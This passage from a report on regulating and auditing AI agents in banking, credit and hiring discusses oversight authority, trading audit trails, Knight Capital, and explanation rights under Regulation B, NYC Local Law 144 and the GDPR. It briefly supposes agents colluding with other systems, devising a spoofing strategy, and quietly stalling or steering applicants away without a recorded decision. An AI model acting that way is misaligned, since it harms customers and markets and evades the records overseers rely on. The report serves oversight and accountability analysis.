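These categories describe who has the authority to stop an action, which may differ from who could stop it in practice. Suppose one employee watches an agent that releases 400 held transfers an hour, leaving her nine seconds for each. Under IOSCO's definition, she is on the loop because the agent would stop if she objected. The OCC's framework is stricter. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises it as requiring the person on the loop to have the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority. An examiner can test for that ability by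 checking the record of the run to see how often the employee objected and how long she took.

IOSCO also warns that complex systems can make it harder to diagnose the root cause of an incident, and that an agent might take undesired steps towards its goal, such as colluding with other systems. It tells supervisors to examine record-keeping, among other areas. Records are needed to detect collusion, for example, because only the exchange of prices over time would reveal it.

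### Audit trails in algorithmic trading

Trading firms have for decades used automated agents, meaning programs that choose each order based on how the market responded to earlier ones. Regulators can reconstruct these programs' actions in considerable detail.

In the United States, exchanges and brokerages report to the Consolidated Audit Trail whenever they receive, send on, change, cancel or execute an order. Identifiers link the reports, so an investigator can follow one order through several firms. The rules have required brokerages to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two firms' records can still differ by up to a tenth of a second, enough to put two fast trades in the wrong sequence.

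Firms must also check orders before they reach the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) market access rule requires US brokerages to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. EU rules require limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on the number of messages a firm sends. They also require a throttle that disables a trading system after it has repeated the same strategy a set number of times. The system stays off until a named member of staff turns it back on. The throttle applies to a sequence of orders, each of which could pass the other checks.

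Once a year, an EU firm that uses algorithmic trading must also assess and validate its own systems, controls and governance. Its risk managers write a report, internal auditors review it, and senior managers approve it. A firm could overlook its own faults, but a regulator can ask for the report and compare it with the trading records. Those records also identify the algorithm or person responsible for each investment decision, whereas the logs of most language-model agents don't distinguish between the two.

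#### Knight Capital

The SEC's investigation of Knight Capital shows how much an investigator can establish from a detailed record. On 1 August 2012, while trying to fill 212 small orders from retail customers, the brokerage's order router sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million.

The fault began when Knight installed the new code it had written for its router on only seven of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003. On the eighth server, the switch still turned on that function.

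That function split a large order into small ones and sent them until a counter showed that the large order was filled. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the old function. As a result, when a customer's order reached the eighth server, the router kept sending small orders long after it had filled the original.

Knight's staff then made the problem worse. Suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working, and the old function began running there too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

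An investigator could use order records alone to establish the number, timing and size of the trades, and to show that the router had sent far more orders than customers had placed. She would need Knight's code, installation history and emails to explain why. The SEC had all of these, so it could trace the loss back through seven years of human decisions and a machine's actions.

The SEC concluded that Knight had broken the market access rule. It found, among other weaknesses, that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Checks on individual orders would not have been enough. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013 without admitting or denying the findings.

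#### What trading records leave out

Order records do not contain the reason for an order. This mattered less for Knight because its router followed fixed code, so investigators who had the code and the state of each server could work out why the router had sent any particular order. Even the company that trained a language model cannot get an equivalent explanation from the model's weights.

The difference is greatest where the law depends on intent. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can trade, usually to move the price. Records can show a suspicious pattern of large orders and quick cancellations, but honest traders also cancel most of their orders. At the trial of Michael Coscia, a US trader convicted of spoofing in 2015, the man who had written his software testified that Coscia wanted it to place large orders as decoys. If an agent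 had worked out the same strategy from an instruction to make a profit, there might have been no such conversation. Investigators would have the agent's stated reasoning only if someone had kept it, and its reliability would be open to doubt.

The audit trail also starts with an order, so it omits what an agent did beforehand and elsewhere. Suppose an agent reads a rumour about a company, emails three clients and then sells the company's shares. The trail contains only the sale. Other rules require the brokerage to keep the emails, but nobody has to link them to the sale, and the brokerage may have no record that the agent read the rumour. If the agent had decided not to sell, the trail would contain nothing, even if that decision lost a client money.

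### A fraud alert from start to finish

Suppose a large national bank in the United States lets its agent handle a fraud alert alone. On Monday, a thief calls the bank, pretends to be a customer and changes the phone number on her account. On Wednesday, he orders a transfer of $6,500 to a new payee.

| Time on Wednesday | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | The fraud model scores the transfer at 0.91, and the bank holds it |
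| 14:03 | The agent reads the customer's transactions for the past year |
| 14:05 | It sends a text message to the number on file, asking whether she ordered the transfer |
| 14:06 | The thief answers yes |
| 14:07 | The agent releases the money and closes the alert as a false alarm |

The bank permits each of these actions. An examiner can fully check the fraud model, which the April guidance covers, and would find that it worked. She can also ask for the agent's approved purpose and find out whether the bank allowed the agent to release a transfer of this size without human approval. The bank remains accountable for the agent even if a vendor supplies it.

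She can reconstruct the run only if the bank chose to keep the necessary records. No US banking rule lists the fields that an agent's log must contain. The log may show that the agent sent a text message, but not whether it had seen that the number was two days old. She then can't tell whether the agent ignored the date or the bank never gave it access to that information.

Under anti-money-laundering rules, a bank that reports a transfer as suspicious must keep the report and its supporting documents for five years. But regulators confirmed in 2025 that a bank does not have to document a decision not to report. The duty to keep evidence is therefore weakest when an agent wrongly closes an alert.

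The customer has a separate right to an explanation. If she disputes the transfer and the bank rejects her claim, federal rules on electronic payments require the bank to explain its findings in writing and, if she asks, to give her the documents it relied on. But the explanation has to address whether she authorised the transfer, which the bank could do without explaining why its agent accepted a text message as proof.

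The examiner could still adapt outcomes analysis by treating each whole run as one result. Suppose the agent released 2,000 held transfers last quarter, and 24 of them (1.2%) later proved fraudulent. If 1.5% of the transfers the bank's human analysts used to release proved fraudulent, the agent appears to be an improvement.

She might then separate the transfers by whether the customer's telephone number had changed in the previous week. In this invented case, only 30 of the 2,000 had a recent change, but they include 20 of the 24 frauds. Two-thirds of those 30 transfers were fraudulent, compared with about 0.2% of the rest. The agent is safe for nearly everyone but gives almost no protection against a thief who changes the number first. She can find this without knowing how the agent reasons, as long as the bank can match each run to the account's history and someone thinks to make the comparison.

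If she finds the pattern, she can't cite the bank for departing from the April guidance or the OCC's framework. But she could use the figures to argue that releasing money on confirmation from whoever holds a newly changed number is an unsafe practice.

To find out why the agent trusted the message, she would need a counterfactual replay, running the agent once with an old telephone number and once with a new one. The framework encourages banks to ask vendors to notify them of model changes, but no rule requires a vendor to keep the old model available for her to run.

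## Credit, hiring and other decisions about individuals

Laws that protect individuals often give people rights only once an organisation has made a decision about them. The bank customer, for example, could demand an explanation only after the bank had rejected her claim. Such laws suit a model that scores an application and returns an answer, but an agent can end somebody's application without anyone recording a decision.

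### Credit: the duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. The regulation's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires a lender that refuses a loan to notify the applicant and either give specific reasons or explain how to request them. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application.

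The lender must give its principal reasons, and they must describe factors it actually considered. It can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the minimum score. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived there too briefly. According to the official comments, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

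These rules work fairly well for a process with fixed stages. If a scoring model passes an applicant and an employee then refuses her after reading the file, the reasons for the refusal must come from the employee's review. If her score was borderline and led to the review, the reasons must come from both stages. But an agent may check a score, ask for documents and check the score again, so it can be hard to say which stage the applicant failed.

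The CFPB once had guidance on applying these rules to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered complex algorithms, and a second CFPB circular (2023) covered the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms. DS News reported that lenders had to give specific reasons even if a black-box model made those reasons hard to identify, and could not simply tick a listed reason that didn't apply.

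The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal did not change the duty, because the circulars were non-binding and the regulation contains no exception for complicated models. A lender that can't identify its agent's reasons therefore still risks breaking the law, though it no longer has the bureau's explanation of how the law applies.

### When delay or redirection amounts to a refusal

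If the carpenter's lender were American, its duties would depend on when his application was complete. The CFPB defines an application as complete once the lender has all the information it regularly obtains and considers for that type of credit. By day 30, the lender had everything on its own assessment form. If that made the application complete, the lender had until day 60 to decide and notify him. Instead, it let the application lapse on day 60, which would break the rule.

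The lender could reply that the application was still incomplete because the agent had asked for client contracts. The definition partly supports this argument because it includes additional information that the lender requests from the applicant, but it also refers to what the lender "regularly" obtains. An auditor could compare runs to see how often the agent asks self-employed applicants for contracts. If it asks only a third of them, the argument is weak.

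If the lender called the application incomplete, it would also have to meet a notice requirement. Within 30 days of receiving an incomplete application, a lender must either notify the applicant of a decision or send a written notice of incompleteness that specifies the missing information, sets a reasonable deadline and warns that the lender will otherwise stop considering the application. The agent did not mention contracts until day 37, so no notice sent by day 30 could have listed them.

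An auditor who read only the last request could miss all of this. If the message on day 54 contained a deadline and a warning, it would look like a proper notice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that if an applicant doesn't answer such a notice in time, the lender has met its notice obligations but must still keep its records.

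The earlier steps make that conclusion doubtful. The message gave the carpenter six days to reply, but each of his previous replies had taken at least eight. Regulation B also requires "reasonable diligence" in collecting information, and under its comments, lenders should contact applicants promptly. The agent could have asked for the accountant's letter on day 2, but it waited until day 17.

Regulation B can therefore deal with a slow refusal if somebody reconstructs the dates, but it does not require the lender to explain what caused the delay. Suppose the lender had sent a refusal on day 60 and given "bank statements out of date" as the reason. That reason would be specific and would describe something the agent had considered, but the carpenter wouldn't learn from it that his file had been complete for a month, which is his best ground for a complaint.

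An agent can also redirect people before they apply. Suppose a woman asks a lender's chat agent whether she could borrow $15,000 for a new roof, and tells it her income. The agent works out that she would not qualify and replies that many customers like the lender's secured credit card. She leaves without applying for the loan.

Under the official comments, her question becomes an application if the lender evaluates her information, decides to decline and tells her so. The agent evaluated her information and decided to decline, but didn't tell her. The lender can therefore argue that she made only an enquiry and that it doesn't have to give her reasons. An auditor could challenge this only if the execution trace showed the evaluation, for example by recording that the agent ran her income through a scoring tool before it mentioned the card.

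The rules on counteroffers leave a similar gap. If an applicant asks for $15,000 and accepts the agent's offer of $5,000, the lender has not taken adverse action and does not have to explain the reduction. That makes sense when she has made a real choice, but less so if the agent used four messages to persuade her that the larger loan would be difficult to get.

#### The narrower US rule on discrimination

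Until July 2026, Regulation B allowed challenges to lending practices that appeared neutral but harmed one group more than others without good justification. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed this "effects test". It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants to statements suggesting that the lender would treat them worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. The chat agent's remark about the credit card contains no such suggestion.

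The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that the organisations that sued in May did not ask the court to block the amendments while the case is pending, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two other organisations sued in October.

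Unless a court intervenes, an auditor can establish ethnic discrimination under Regulation B only by showing that a lending agent treated people differently because of their ethnicity, or that somebody designed or applied a neutral criterion with the intention of disadvantaging them. Evidence that the agent's requests for documents delay one ethnic group more than others is not enough, although the Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on effects for home loans. The auditor could test for different treatment by counterfactual replay, changing only the details that indicate ethnicity. Intention is harder to establish because the amended regulation does not specify whose intention counts when a language model chooses the criterion as it goes.

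### Hiring: the impact ratio

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies when an employer uses an automated employment decision tool to screen candidates for a job or employees for promotion, and the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before its use, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. The law does not require the employer to tell rejected candidates why the tool rejected them.

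The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, their selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The city sets no minimum ratio, but many employers look to the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem.

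Suppose an employer screens 8,000 male and 8,000 female applicants in three stages, and each stage advances 50% of the men and 45% of the women who reach it.

| Stage | Men who advance | Women who advance | Ratio at this stage | Ratio since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading CVs | 4,000 of 8,000 | 3,600 of 8,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Written test | 2,000 of 4,000 | 1,620 of 3,600 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
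| Interview by chat | 1,000 of 2,000 | 729 of 1,620 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Each stage has a ratio of 0.9, which is above 0.8, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, which is below it. A woman who applies is therefore 27% less likely than a man to pass all three stages.

Local Law 144 requires a ratio for each tool but not for the whole process. If the employer buys a different tool for each stage, three auditors can each report 0.90. The city's rules allow an auditor to calculate the selection rate as a share of everyone who applied for the position, but she may instead count only the people who reached the tool. An auditor of the last tool who counted all applicants would get 0.73, but she would need the employer to give her the figures for the earlier stages.

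If one agent handles all three stages, the law arguably treats it as one tool. The auditor should then measure from application to final selection, and also report each stage separately so the employer knows where to look for the cause.

The choice of denominator matters even more when an agent delays people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. The agent finishes screening 90 men and advances 45. It keeps asking many of the women for more details, so it finishes screening only 60 women and advances 30. Among completed screenings, the selection rate is 50% for both sexes and the impact ratio is 1. Among all applicants, the rates are 45% and 30%, and the ratio is 0.67. An auditor who looked only at completed screenings would find no difference between the sexes, because that data leaves out the 40 women and 10 men whose screenings the agent never finished.

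#### Enforcement in New York

The New York State Comptroller audited the law's enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found only one.

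The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor a bias audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This is a basic weakness in the law's design, because the employer decides whether its tool plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply, and a candidate who doesn't know about the tool has no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department reviewed bias audits inadequately and has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Better reviews would catch missing audits, but they would not produce a ratio for the whole process unless the department started asking for one.

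### The EU's right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any decision that an organisation makes by automated processing alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The organisation may make such decisions only in limited cases, such as when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

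The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained that phrase in February 2025. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK, the subject of a credit profile, had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the company can't use the complexity of its system as a reason not to give one. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell CK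 how far different personal data would have changed the result.

#### Explaining a path the agent chose as it went

Dun & Bradstreet presumably had a scoring procedure before CK applied for her phone contract, so somebody could describe it. The lending agent started with instructions and a set of permitted documents, but it had no fixed procedure for the carpenter. It decided during the run what to request and when.

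To satisfy the Court's test, the lender would have to select the steps that mattered in the carpenter's case and explain them in a few sentences. It might tell him that his file was complete on day 30, that the agent then asked for client contracts because his income varied, and that his bank statements went out of date while it waited for the contracts. A general description of the agent would not satisfy the test, because the words "actually applied" refer to what happened in his case. Sending him the whole execution trace would not satisfy it either.

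The lender can take the dates from the record, but it would need counterfactual replay to support the word "because". It can therefore give the procedure and principles for a path like this only if it has kept a good record and, for the reasons, a version of the agent it can still run.

The Court's suggestion of explaining how different personal data would have changed the result is less suitable for an agent. The lender could truthfully tell the carpenter that his application would not have lapsed if he had answered the last request within six days. Because that explanation changes a fact about him, it makes the lapse look like his fault. To see what the lender did wrong, he needs to know what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently given the same facts.

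The carpenter may learn more by requesting a copy of his personal data, which Article 15 also entitles him to. The Court treated a credit profile that the company had generated as covered by that right, and the agent's messages to him and notes about him would probably be covered too. If the lender objects that some of the material is a trade secret, it must give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much he may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

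#### Human approval at the last step

Article 22 may apply to a lender even if a person approves every decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the 2025 judgment builds on an earlier one about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court held in that 2023 case that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a loan officer's approval would not take a case out of scope if the officer nearly always follows the agent's recommendation, but it probably would if the officer reads the file and often disagrees. The record should show which kind of review took place, as with the bank employee who watches held transfers.

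Approval at the last step also does not protect applicants who never reach it. No loan officer saw the carpenter's application, although the lender can point out that only officers refuse applications. If letting his application lapse counts as a decision, the agent made it alone. The GDPR's recitals describe a decision broadly and give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so he can reasonably argue that it does count, but the Court has not ruled on an application that an agent allowed to lapse.

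Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap left by human approval. It covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit and recruitment, even if a person makes the final choice. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The requirement to explain the system's role suits agents well, since a lender would have to disclose that its agent chose which documents to collect and determined when the file was ready. But the article applies only if the deployer has made a decision, and the lender would deny that it made one about the carpenter.

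It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The Act originally set 2 August 2026, and when the EU postponed the high-risk rules and the logging duties, it did so for a chapter that does not include Article 86. On a literal reading, the right already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which Annex III systems are high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A lender could reasonably argue that it has no duty to explain its decisions before then, so an applicant can safely rely on the article only from that date.

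### Whether reasons for the result are enough

There is a good case for giving people accurate reasons for the final result without any of this history, and leaving auditors to measure outcomes. Someone refused a loan or a job needs grounds to contest the decision, and a long account of an agent's actions may hide them. The Court of Justice made much the same point when it rejected a description of every step, as did the CFPB when it advised against giving more than four reasons. Unfair patterns are also easier to find in statistics than in any one person's file.

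An accurate short answer would largely have been enough for CK. She needed to know which of her data had produced the poor assessment so that she could correct a mistake or argue that the factor was unfair.

It would also have worked for the three-stage screen. An auditor can calculate 0.73 without reading any trajectories, as long as she counts every applicant. She needs to examine the process only to find out what causes the gap.

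The carpenter's case is harder. He received no final result, so the lender had no decision to explain, and even an accurate reason ("bank statements out of date") would have left out his main complaint. If the lender counts lapses, its outcome statistics might show that many applications from self-employed people lapse, but they would not show that his file was complete on day 30. The statistics would also leave out the woman who asked about a roof, because the lender never recorded an application from her.

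Whether an outcome audit can prove discrimination also depends on the law. Under the amended Regulation B, a difference in outcomes between groups no longer establishes discrimination, so an auditor with only the statistics would have to examine the agent's runs to find out why it treated people as it did.

Most people should therefore receive only a short explanation, but the organisation still needs to keep a full record. The carpenter could make his case with one page that gave the dates of the four requests and the day his file became complete. The lender can write that page only from a full record, and an auditor or court would need the record to check it.

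Some of the difficulty would disappear if the law treated an application as refused when the organisation didn't decide within a fixed time. Regulation B's 30-day limit comes close to this for complete applications. Extending it to all applications would give people like the carpenter a right to reasons and include them in the outcome statistics. A lender would object that some applicants lose interest, but it could deal with those cases by showing that it had asked for everything at once and warned them of the deadline.
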